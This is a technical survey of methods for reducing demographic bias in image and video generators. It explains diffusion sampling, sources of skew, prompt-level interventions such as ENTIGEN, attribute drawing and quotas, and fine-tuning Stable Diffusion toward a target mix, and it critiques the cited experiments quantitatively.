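# Prompt-level and built-in methods for reducing demographic bias in image and video generators

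## How image and video generators choose whom to depict, and where that can be changed

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture, and a text-to-video generator turns it into a short clip. Well-known examples are Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E and Sora, and Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. When a prompt mentions a person, the generator has to show somebody with an apparent gender, skin colour and age, even if the user specified none of them. A prompt that leaves the attribute under study unstated, such as "a nurse at work", is called neutral. The attributes the model depicts in response to a neutral prompt are its default.

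When a prompt doesn't specify a person's demographics, image and video generators tend to follow stereotypes and often greatly exaggerate them. People who want a different mix can change the words that reach the generator (a prompt-level method) or change the generator itself (a built-in method). Researchers disagree about which works better, partly because they disagree about where in the system the bias arises.

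Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran neutral prompts for 20 occupations, in five phrasings, through four versions of Stable Diffusion and sorted the 8,000 images by apparent gender with an automatic classifier. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images, and in 57.6% of those for the ten occupations that women have historically dominated. Women are 82% of US social workers but were 22% of the social workers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew. They are 48% of scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists drawn, depending on the version. The share of men did not fall steadily in newer versions. It was 77.0% in version 1.5, 81.0% in the later SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These are fairly old open models, but *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a similar result for Midjourney, with men in 73.9% of 134 images covering 67 occupations.

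Generators usually depict nurses as women. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) used the video model Open-Sora to generate 100 clips of a nurse working. Most showed women, while most clips of CEOs and doctors showed men. The default gender therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model, and an average over occupations can hide opposite skews.

### From prompt to picture

Most of these systems are diffusion models. A text encoder first converts a prompt such as "a nurse at work" into a text embedding, a numerical form that conditions everything afterwards. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Newer systems often use a full language model instead. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a frozen language model that also reads images. The *Qwen-Image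 Technical Report* (2025), on its predecessor, also describes a system prompt, which gives the language model standing instructions on how to interpret what the user typed.

The picture starts as random noise. During training, developers blend noise into real images in many small steps, so that an image $x_0$ becomes, at step $t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

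where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0. A second network, the denoiser, learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy image. Generation runs this backwards: begin with pure noise, predict the noise in it, remove a little, repeat.

To make the result match the prompt, the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt's embedding $E_p$ and one with the embedding of an empty text, $E_\varnothing$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them, a trick known as classifier-free guidance:

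$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, E_\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(x_t, E_p) - \epsilon(x_t, E_\varnothing)].$$

When $s$ is above 1, the image moves further towards the text than the plain prediction would take it. Zhong and colleagues set $s$ to 7.5 and used 50 steps. If the embedding of "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", then at each of the 50 steps, moving towards the text partly means moving towards an image of a woman. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

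No component in this sequence is designed to pick a gender. The same prompt always produces the same embedding, but the starting noise varies. Some noise becomes a woman and some becomes a man, and the default is the proportion between them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the bare prompt "a photo of a doctor".

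It is less clear when during denoising a depicted person's gender is determined. Zhong and colleagues hold that early steps fix identity and later ones refine it, so they apply their correction early. *LightFair* (2025), a method for Stable Diffusion, makes the opposite claim, that details conveying gender or race emerge late, and so applies its correction late. The models differ, which may explain some of the disagreement, but neither account looks settled.

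In video generation, the noise covers a whole sequence of frames, and one text embedding conditions all of them at every step. The nurse has to remain the same person throughout, so a correction that changes only some frames can make a face flicker or drift. Counting is also harder because a clip may contain several people, and the main one may leave the shot and return. Zhong and colleagues therefore label whole clips instead of single frames.

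### Where the skew comes from

Training data explains a good part of whom image generators depict. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million depictions of people in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. About 42% showed men and 35% women. White people were the largest racial group at roughly 28%, about four times the next largest, although more than half of the depictions gave no clear racial cue. For each of a long list of social categories, such as "sailor", the researchers then compared the share of women in images whose captions used the word with the share of women when Stable Diffusion 1.1 or 1.4 drew it. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between categories. Those models were trained on parts of a larger sister collection, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in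 for their training data. The equivalent analysis for race was inconclusive.

That leaves about a third of the variation for indirect associations and for whatever the model adds, which can be a lot. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites a case in which women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but about 10% of those in the output.

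Researchers disagree about which component adds the skew. The experiments in *LightFair* covered 80 occupations, with 500 images each. The more an occupation's text embedding leaned towards pictures of one gender, the more skewed the generated images were. In a smaller test on six occupations, the images were more skewed than the embeddings, which suggests that the text encoder introduces a skew and the denoiser amplifies it. Zhong and colleagues call the encoder the primary source, because the skew in the embeddings matches the skew in the output for four occupations, and because the generator reliably draws a man or a woman when the prompt specifies one.

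This seems too strong, because the encoder and denoiser both learn from web images and could share a bias without one causing the other's. A denoiser that can draw a male nurse on request may also still favour women when the text leaves gender open. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) argue that both components are biased and have adapted to each other. In their tests, methods that edited only one component improved the balance but produced many more images that did not recognisably show what the prompt asked for, such as a nurse.

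Tuning after the main training can skew depictions further. Developers often adjust a generator with a reward model, a network that scores images for quality or likely human approval. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from noise that produced people of a known race under a neutral prompt, then optimised the noise for a higher score. Of the non-White subjects, 89.2% came out looking White with the reward model HPS and 76.1% with ImageReward. The generator's weights were unchanged, so the experiment shows which direction the scores favour, not how much a retrained model would change. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video models, traces gender and ethnic preferences from human ratings to the reward models that learn from them.

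Finally, a prompt's wording can change whom a generator depicts. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) found that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Men appeared in 82.1% of Midjourney images when the prompt named an occupation and 65.7% when it described the role instead. Words added to a prompt to correct the default also have associations of their own.

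### Places to intervene

| Method | What happens to "a nurse at work" | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | The prompt gains a request for fairness or diversity, without a word on whom to depict in this image | User, company offering the service |
| Explicit attribute prompt | It becomes "a male nurse at work" | User, company |
| Randomly drawn attribute | Software draws "male" or "female" afresh for each image and writes it in | Company, or a user with a script |
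| Rewriting by a language model | A language model decides what to add, and when | Company, or a user with a separate chatbot |
| Changed system prompt | The user's words stay as they are; the standing instructions around them change | Company, holder of the weights |
| Training data | Developers rebalance the images of nurses before training | Whoever trains the model |
| Fine-tuning | Further training shifts the weights towards a chosen mix | Holder of the weights |
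| Reward | The score used in tuning stops favouring one group | Holder of the weights |
| Text embedding | A calculation moves the embedding of "nurse" away from "female nurse" | Holder of the weights |
| Sampling | Extra guidance steers the denoising steps, or someone selects the starting noise | Holder of the weights |

Adding a general instruction to a prompt is very different from adding an explicit attribute. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included both among its comparison methods. One appended sentences such as "Please avoid gender bias," which don't specify whom to depict, and it isn't obvious what avoiding bias means for a single picture of a single nurse. The other wrote a specific group into the prompt for each image and spread the groups evenly. The paper treated this second method as an upper bound on what the remaining methods could achieve.

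Quotas are an alternative to random drawing. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) have a language model write one prompt per group and then allocate images in proportion to the target shares, so a group with share $q_i$ gets about $q_iN$ of $N$ images. A random draw meets the target only on average, whereas a quota fixes how many images of each group are requested in every batch. Neither method helps when someone generates only one image.

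Mansi and colleagues list 17 earlier built-in methods. Ten edit the denoiser, four edit the text encoder, and three steer the generation run without editing either. None edits both. Fine-tuning needs computing power once, but Smith and colleagues point out that guidance during sampling slows down every image.

Users' access to a model limits their options more than the table suggests. Someone who uses a closed service through a website can change only the prompt. The company that runs the service controls what happens between the text box and the generator, including rewriting that the user may never see. Someone who has the model's weights can change everything else, and for open models this doesn't require much hardware. Gupta and Brown ran all four of their models on a consumer graphics card. Fu and colleagues describe embedding edits as compatible with "black-box" models, whose internals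 users can't access. That description is too broad, because their method needs a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts an outside embedding in place of text, so it won't work with a service that accepts only text.

Papers are inconsistent about which methods work through the prompt and which work inside the model. Nizam and Davis describe Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method by Felix Friedrich and colleagues, as guidance injected into denoising, which users of closed systems cannot apply. Zhong and colleagues implement it as random prompt editing, and Fu and colleagues list it under both prompt-based and post-hoc methods. Learned prompt tokens are also hard to classify. ITI-GEN, for example, adds "tokens" to the prompt, but these are embedding vectors learned from reference photographs, and users cannot type them. Zhong and colleagues call their own method "prompt-level", although it changes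 the embedding rather than the words.

From here on, a method counts as prompt-level only if it changes nothing but words. Learned tokens and embedding edits are therefore built-in. Changing a system prompt is prompt-level, even where only the company can do it. Having a specially trained language model rewrite the prompt is also prompt-level, as long as the generator stays the same.

### Measuring the result, and choosing a target

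The basic measurement is the share of each group among the images for one prompt, where "woman" or "Black" means how the person looks to a classifier or a human annotator. (Classifiers make mistakes and small batches mislead.) The next step is to compare those shares with a target distribution, the mix the method is supposed to produce. Nizam and Davis add up the squared gaps,

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

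with $p_i$ the observed share of group $i$ and $q_i$ its target. Fu and colleagues use a score that runs from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all $k$ groups appear equally often:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |p_i - 1/k|}{2(1 - 1/k)}.$$

Zhong and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose 80% of the nurses are women and the target is half. The squared gaps sum to 0.18, the score of Fu and colleagues is 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.05. If all the nurses are women, the three values are 0.5, 0 and 0.216. Scores from papers that use different measures therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same set of images.

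A method can also reach its target by degrading the image, so researchers also measure prompt alignment, or how well the output depicts what the user asked for. They usually use CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image. However, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the scoring models they tested, including CLIP, tend to rate images higher when the person's gender matches the majority in the depicted occupation. A method that produces more male nurses may therefore receive a lower score for doing so.

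None of these measures can determine which demographic mix to aim for. Equal shares would make half the nurses men, whereas real-world shares would make 87% of them women, going by the US figure that Gupta and Brown use. Real-world shares also depend on the population chosen and how occupations are grouped. Gupta and Brown's figure for cleaners, 46% women, combines janitors at about 29% and housekeeping cleaners at about 89%. Nizam and Davis's system offers a third option by letting the user choose the mix and then checking the output against that choice.

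These targets conflict, so Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, score equal representation and fidelity to real-world statistics separately. They also score how readily a model follows requests that run against stereotype. Smith and colleagues criticize most papers for adopting a target without defending it, since any target "presuppose[s] a value claim". If a generator depicts every nurse as a woman, its share of women is 13 percentage points above that of the American nursing workforce and 50 points above parity, and no experiment can determine which gap should be closed.

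## Asking for diversity in the prompt: the ethical intervention experiments

The easiest way to try to change the demographic mix a generator produces by default is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for fairness. This usually changes who appears, but it does not reliably balance the mix and sometimes replaces one skew with another. Choosing a demographic attribute first and naming it in the prompt works much better, as long as the generator depicts that attribute.

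### The ENTIGEN benchmark

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* They called the sentences they added to prompts ethical interventions and their set of 246 prompts ENTIGEN. The set covered 25 professions, eight things a person might wear (such as a suit or makeup) and three wedding subjects. A typical pair was "a photo of a doctor" and the same words followed by "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". Other versions mentioned skin colour or culture. All were general instructions that gave no visual clue about whom to depict. As a control, the researchers also added moral advice unrelated to demographics, such as "if honesty is the best policy".

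The models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two small open generators, minDALL-E and DALL-E mini, all long out of date. For each profession $k$ the researchers counted the images of men, $m_k$, and of women, $w_k$, and calculated

$$\frac{\sum_k |m_k - w_k|}{\sum_k (m_k + w_k)}.$$

A score of 0 means equal numbers in every profession, and 1 means that each profession had only one gender. CLIP labelled gender across the whole set. It agreed with human annotators on 78–85% of gender labels but only 67–78% of skin-colour labels, so the researchers left skin colour to people, who labelled a much smaller selection. The CLIP scores for professions were:

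| Added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL-E | DALL-E mini | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

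The "irrespective" sentence reduced the skew in all three models, though none came close to balance. A slightly different sentence increased the skew in minDALL-E. The sentence about compassion, which doesn't mention gender, reduced the skew in DALL-E mini more than either sentence that does. Some of the change must therefore come from chance or from adding any words to the prompt.

The human labels raise the same doubt about gender. For Stable Diffusion, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.68 with the "irrespective" sentence, but it fell further, to 0.53, with the irrelevant line about honesty. The result for skin colour is more convincing, because the score fell from 1 to 0.5 with the relevant sentence but only to 0.85 and 0.73 with the two irrelevant ones. However, annotators judged only doctors and police officers in the profession category. With nine images per profession, even a perfectly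 balanced generator would score about 0.27 on average.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that image quality did not decline, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for professions. Annotators counted how many images showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt. When the prompt included the gender sentence, the average per profession fell from 8.5 to 3 for Stable Diffusion and from 8.5 to 5.5 for DALL-E mini. With that sentence, Stable Diffusion also tended to draw several people in one picture. The score left out those images because annotators couldn't assign them a single gender.

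The added sentences seem to have worked more through association than as instructions. In the training captions the researchers checked, "culture" appeared with "Indian" 394 times and "Chinese" 322 times, but with "Western" only 75 times. Consistent with these counts, adding "from diverse cultures" to the wedding prompts moved the images away from Western weddings. Some defaults reversed, with DALL-E mini putting makeup on men and Stable Diffusion generating more policewomen than policemen. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know how models respond to the sentences and did not recommend them as a practical remedy.

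Nizam and Davis later used ENTIGEN as a comparison method on Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion, and measured skin tone across 30 occupations. The target was one third each for light, medium and dark skin. With the intervention, 78% of the people in high-status occupations and 93% of those in low-status ones had dark skin. The sum of squared gaps from the target rose from 0.129 without the intervention to 0.378 with it. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions rarely mentioning light skin, which gives words for dark skin a stronger effect. However, the original ENTIGEN sentences don't name a skin tone, so either that explanation is incomplete or they tested something rather different from the 2022 wording.

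### Five models from 2025

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on five much better generators. The researchers wrote neutral prompts for a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, then added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes". The longer prompt also asked for a single person and a realistic style. Each model made ten images per prompt, and people labelled the resulting set of about 500.

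The table below shows their gender results, averaged over the five occupations. The last two columns give the average distance from an equal split, in percentage points, where 50 means that every occupation had only one gender.

| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, with instruction | Distance from half, neutral | Distance from half, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 | 30 |
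| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |

Every model generated more women when the prompt asked for diversity, but only SDXL Turbo moved clearly closer to an equal split. With neutral prompts, eight of the 25 combinations of model and occupation produced only men and seven produced only women. With the diversity instruction, 13 produced only women and none produced only men.

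DALL-E 3 had the least stereotyped defaults, with women making up 70% of its CEOs and 30% of its nurses. With the instruction, all of its CEOs and software engineers were women. The CEOs became more racially diverse, going from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 40% White and 20% Black, but the software engineers went from 90% Asian to 100%.

Asking for diversity strongly changed the output of Google's Imagen 4. The share of women rose from 0% to 90% in its images of engineers and fell from 100% to 40% in its images of nurses, which is one of the better results in the study. The share of CEOs shown as White fell from 100% to 0%.

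FLUX.1-dev, an open model, changed least on average, though not in every job. Women rose from none to 43% of its engineers, who were also evenly split among Asian, Black and White people. But women fell to 33% of its CEOs from 56% under the neutral prompt, which was already close to parity.

SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, often went from one extreme to another. Its athletes changed from all men to all women, its nurses from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. xAI's Grok-2 Image did much the same with gender. Its CEOs and engineers changed from all men to all women, though 90% of its athletes remained men. Its nurses, engineers and teachers no longer included any White people.

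Ten images per cell is very few, and Raza and colleagues call the work a pilot. With samples that small, a perfectly balanced generator would deviate from an even split by about 12 percentage points on average, so the changes for FLUX and Grok in the last two columns mean little. But chance can't plausibly explain average deviations of 30 to 50 points, or a complete reversal from ten men to ten women.

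### Why the request doesn't balance a set

The prompt included an instruction for diversity "across the batch", but the sample code that Raza and colleagues published requests only one image at a time.

Image generators normally start each image from new random noise that carries no information about earlier images, so each depicted person's gender is a separate draw from the same distribution, $p(\text{attribute} \mid \text{text})$. Adding a sentence to the prompt changes that distribution, but no mechanism moves it towards equal shares. The new distribution depends on what the added words tend to accompany in the training images.

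If the longer prompt gives each image a 95% chance of showing a woman, ten independent images will all show women about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Each image still satisfies the request, because a picture of a female doctor is a good response to "a doctor of either gender". Sora failed in this way when prompts said that a person "could be male or female".

A single image can show diversity only by including several people. Stable Diffusion seems to have done this in the ENTIGEN test. Raza and colleagues ruled it out by asking for one person per image, so diversity could appear only across a set of images.

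Some built-in methods let images in a set influence each other. *Particle Guidance* (2023) samples several images jointly and pushes them apart. For a prompt about a baby eating cake, ordinary sampling tended to produce a brown-haired White child, while joint sampling varied the babies' hair and skin colour. *Couple to Control* (2026) instead spreads out the starting noises. Each noise, taken alone, still follows the usual distribution, so each image has the same chance of showing a woman as before. Spreading out the noises may make a lopsided batch less likely, but if the default is 95% women, the expected share remains 95%.

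### Choosing the attribute outside the generator

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) explains the use of randomly drawn attributes by treating a generator's output as a mixture. Given a neutral prompt, the model implicitly selects an attribute and then generates a person who has it. The method replaces the model's hidden probabilities with chosen ones, draws an attribute from those, and adds it to the prompt as text such as "gender: non-binary".

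Let $r_k$ be the probability that the software asks for group $k$. The share of images that show group $j$ is then

$$P(j) = \sum_k r_k \, P(j \mid \text{the prompt asks for } k).$$

If the generator always draws the group named in the prompt, every term except $k=j$ is zero and $P(j) = r_j$. Setting $r$ to the target distribution then produces that distribution, apart from random sampling variation.

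This generally fails when compliance is imperfect. Suppose the target for nurses is half women and half men, and the generator always draws a woman when asked for one but draws a man in only 80% of the images that request one. The share of women is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The share could still be 50% if the generator failed equally often on requests for women and for men, because the errors would cancel, but many images would not match their prompts. Only full compliance guarantees the target share for every possible target.

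Software can compensate for known failure rates. In this example, its prompts would specify a woman 37.5% of the time and a man 62.5% of the time, so the share of women would be $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. *VersusDebias* (2024) takes roughly this approach and fits its lists of attributes to each generator. But if the generator draws men in only 30% of the images where the prompt specifies them, no choice of $r$ can produce more than 30% men.

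Sakurai and Sato's results show a gap of this kind. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and had a language model list the attributes to vary for each prompt. When GPT-4o supplied the list, the share of White men among generated CEOs fell from 86% to 24%. This is still well above an even draw, which would give only 5–7%, because GPT-4o usually listed seven racial groups and two or three genders. Either the added words often had no effect on the images, or the automatic labelling, which matched each image to its most similar reference pictures, was unreliable.

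The list can also be wrong. When the language model DeepSeek-V3 supplied it, at least 94% of the nurses were still women. Sakurai and Sato suggest that the model overcorrected. A simpler explanation may be that nurse was one of the 14 occupations, out of 131, for which DeepSeek listed "female" as the only gender. In that case, no draw could have produced a request for a man.

Nizam and Davis got better results with fixed quotas than with random draws. On the same 30 occupations where ENTIGEN had raised the error to 0.378, naming a group in each prompt reduced it to 0.030. It also reduced the error on the three other generators they tried, for example from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo. The advantage over a general instruction is large, but the comparison uses one set of headshot prompts and one automatic measure of skin tone.

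### Two early methods with a stated target

In *PreciseDebias*, Clemmer, Ding and Feng trained a language model to choose which demographic group to add to a prompt. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 560 prompts so that it would turn "a nurse" into "a Hispanic nurse" or "a Black nurse" in proportions set in advance. Their example for nurses used US employment figures, which set the Black share at 12.6%. After each round of training, they counted how often each group appeared in the rewritten prompts and trained harder on the groups that fell short. About ten rounds worked best.

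One reason to use a language model is that simple rules misread prompts. A rule that searched for racial terms left "A construction worker stands next to a white truck" unchanged because it matched "white", which describes the truck. Another rule produced "Hispanic Jim from accounting".

Stable Diffusion usually followed the rewritten prompts. By the researchers' own inspection, the specified gender appeared in 2,860 of 2,866 images and the specified ethnicity in 97.6% of 4,487, but the rate for Hispanic people was lower, at 91.9%. The mix therefore came fairly close to its target, with slightly too few Hispanic people. The design is cumbersome, though, because the language model learns the proportions in training and has to be retrained to change them. A random number generator could choose the gender and ethnicity instead, leaving only the wording to the language model.

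In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) considered the case of a newspaper editor who can't retrain the image generator. They asked DALL-E 3 to illustrate 200 invented headlines about career success, none of which mentioned gender or race. All but three of the images (98.5%) showed men. When the prompt listed "male, female" and told the system to select one, the share of men fell to 71%. When it also specified 50% each, the share fell to 56%, which is within the range expected by chance from even draws.

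This result is much better than a general instruction usually gets, probably because the prompt made the system name an attribute before drawing the image. A language model must have been involved, since the system reported its selection in words. The system also handled five headlines at a time, so it may have been able to take its earlier choices into account. The same approach worked less well for nine racial groups, and Indigenous, Southeast Asian and Pacific Islander people remained under-represented.

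DebiasPI adds a count of how many images of each group are still needed, and instructs the system to stop using a group once its count reaches zero. In a 50-image test with a target of 90% women, the method produced 45 women and five men, and a separate classifier confirmed the result. For race, an equal target gave five or six people in each of the nine groups. The paper also reports exactly meeting a target of 90% White people, but it lists 40 White people out of 50, which is 80%. Researchers have since tried using feedback from past outputs in video generation too.

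The count can come from an outside classifier or from the system's own record of whom it drew. The system's record lists the intended group, which may differ from the one in the picture. Skin tone was the hardest attribute to control. Even with a target weighted heavily towards light skin, DALL-E 3 never produced the four palest shades on the ten-step Monk scale. The counter can stop the system from choosing a group that has reached its quota, but it can't make the generator produce a group that it doesn't draw.

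## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion towards a chosen demographic mix

Someone who has a generator's weights can train the model until neutral prompts produce the mix they want, instead of relying on prompt wording. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and cut the average gap between men and women by about two-thirds, far more than a general instruction did. But they didn't compare their method with prompts that name a gender, and it worked less well on prompts worded differently from those used in training.

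### How the training works

In each training step, the current model generates a batch of images from one neutral prompt. A face detector crops the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to each group. The software then works out which group each image should show for the batch to match the target distribution.

To do so, it draws one label per image at random from the target distribution and matches labels to images so that the faces need to change as little as possible. Let $p^{(i)}$ be the classifier's probabilities for image $i$, and let $u^{(j)}$ be a drawn label, written as 1 for the chosen group and 0 for the rest. The best matching $\sigma$ minimises

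$$\sum_i \lVert p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \rVert_2 .$$

Averaging over all possible draws gives the probability that each image should show each group. The likeliest group becomes the image's target.

Suppose a batch contains eight men and two women, and the target is an equal split. The number of "woman" labels varies between draws but averages five. The matching assigns these labels first to the two women, then to the men whose faces the classifier scores as most feminine. For gender, Shen and colleagues ignored any target label with a probability below 80%.

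| Images, from most to least feminine face | Chance of the label "woman" | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| The two women | 99.9%, 98.9% | Keeps them as women |
| First and second man | 94.5%, 82.8% | Pushes them towards "woman" |
| Third and fourth man | 62.3%, 37.7% | Sets no gender target |
| Remaining four men | 17.2% down to 0.1% | Keeps them as men |

A fixed quota of five women would have required changing a third man to a woman. Random labels leave the borderline cases unchanged, which makes sense because even a balanced generator would often produce four or six women out of ten.

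The first part of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the classifier's error against these targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c^{(i)} \ge C]\,\bigl(-\log p^{(i)}_{y^{(i)}}\bigr),$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the target group, $c^{(i)}$ its probability and $C$ the cutoff. If the classifier gives a man a 10% chance of being a woman and his target is "woman", he adds 2.3 to the sum. A man whose target is "man", and whom the classifier is 95% sure about, adds only 0.05. Almost all the pressure therefore falls on the two men who have to change.

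On its own, this loss could reward ugly or irrelevant pictures that satisfy the classifier, so two further terms discourage this. The first compares each picture with one that a frozen copy of the original model generates from the same prompt and starting noise. It penalises differences between the two, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, a network trained on images without captions. In the gender experiment, this penalty had a weight of 8 when the original picture already showed the target gender. When the gender had to change, the weight dropped to 1.6 for the background and 0.32 for the face. The second term compares each generated face with the most similar one in a collection of real photographs, and penalises faces that resemble none of them.

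The last step is to work out how each trained weight affected the loss. This is hard because the picture comes from about 20 denoising steps, each of which starts from the previous step's output. The exact gradient multiplies effects across all those steps and becomes enormous and erratic. When Shen and colleagues tried it on a simple test task, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. They fixed this by treating each step's input as given and weighting all steps equally:

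$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} \approx -\sum_t \frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta},$$

where $z_0$ is the finished image in compressed form, $\theta$ the trained weights and $\epsilon^{(t)}$ the noise predicted at step $t$. This isn't the true gradient, but the loss fell steadily with it.

The main experiments trained only the text encoder and left the denoiser unchanged. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and freezes everything else.

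### The comparison with prompts and other methods

The training prompts used a single template, "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", with 1,000 occupations. The test used 50 other occupations, including senator, butcher and cardiologist, with 60 images per occupation for gender, 80 for race and 160 for the two combined. Separately trained classifiers labelled the images.

The bias score is the average difference between the shares of every pair of groups. For gender, this is the difference between the shares of men and women, so 0.67 means that about 84% of the people shown for a typical occupation had the same gender. The highest possible score depends on the number of groups, and the first row of the table gives it for each column. The other rows give each method's score when aimed at the attribute in that column.

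| Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one group ever appears | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unchanged | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Ethical intervention (added sentence) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| debiasVL (edits the text embedding) | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| UCE (edits attention weights) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Concept Algebra (corrects the denoiser's predictions) | 0.47 | not tested | not tested |
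| Fine-tuning | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A gap of 0.23 corresponds to a split of roughly 62 to 38. With 60 images, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance, so the fine-tuned model was closer to balance than that split. Training on gender and race together gave a smaller gender gap of 0.16, but training on race alone raised the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.74.

Fine-tuning left prompt alignment unchanged at 0.39, while the ethical intervention reduced it to 0.36 or 0.37. The lead author informally checked a few images for each of 19 prompts written by real users and noticed some unnatural skin, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of Snoop Dogg. The original model makes odd images too.

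The prompt baseline was weak because it used an ENTIGEN sentence, such as the one ending "irrespective of their gender", which doesn't tell the generator whom to draw. Adding "male" or "female" at random would be a stronger baseline. Shen and colleagues discuss this idea, as used in Fair Diffusion, and object that it fails for occupations the software doesn't know in advance. But that problem comes from looking up occupations in a fixed list, and a language model could recognise them instead.

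Naming a randomly chosen gender in each prompt, a baseline the experiment did not include, might well have beaten fine-tuning. When PreciseDebias named a gender in the prompt, Stable Diffusion almost always drew it. With compliance that high, an even random draw should leave almost no gap beyond chance and score about 0.10 on this test. This is only an estimate, because the two studies used different prompts. The experiment shows that fine-tuning beats a vague request for fairness, but not whether it beats an explicit attribute prompt.

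The results for debiasVL, one of the built-in baselines, also depended on the prompt template. In the main test, it made gender bias much worse, with a score of 0.98. When Shen and colleagues changed the prompt to "A photo of a [occupation]." and kept everything else the same, it scored 0.38, against 0.61 for the unchanged model.

### Five trained tokens

Shen and colleagues also tried training different parts of the model to reduce gender bias. Training the text encoder gave a gap of 0.23, training the denoiser 0.22, and training both 0.17. Surprisingly, training only five "soft tokens" placed before the prompt, without changing any of the model's weights, still gave a gap of 0.24.

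A soft token is a list of numbers used like a word in the text encoder's input, but it doesn't correspond to any actual word. This version of the method trained five soft tokens, each with 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it trained only 3,840 numbers in total. The same five tokens preceded every occupation, from senator to cosmetologist, so they couldn't work just by adding the idea of "woman". That would have reduced the gender imbalance in images of senators but increased it in images of cosmetologists.

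With the right input, the original encoder and denoiser can evidently produce a much more even mix without being told whom to draw. So when a written instruction fails, the model doesn't necessarily need new weights. People may not have found the right words, or no combination of real words may have the same effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The five tokens count as built-in here, like other learned tokens, because finding them required the same gradients through the sampling process as training the encoder did. They also resemble a prompt-level method, since a company could insert them before every request as easily as it inserts a sentence.

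*ITI-GEN* (2023) learns tokens with less computation because it doesn't send gradients through the generator. It uses a few dozen reference photographs for each category, such as each skin tone, and adjusts the tokens so that their effect on the text embedding mirrors the difference between the sets of photographs. Unlike the five tokens above, each set of tokens represents one category, so the software has to use every set equally often to get a balanced batch. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (2024) describes the simpler alternative of writing the categories into the prompt. ITI-GEN is therefore closer to a quota of explicit attribute prompts, with photographs in place of written categories, and should be most useful for attributes that are hard to put into words.

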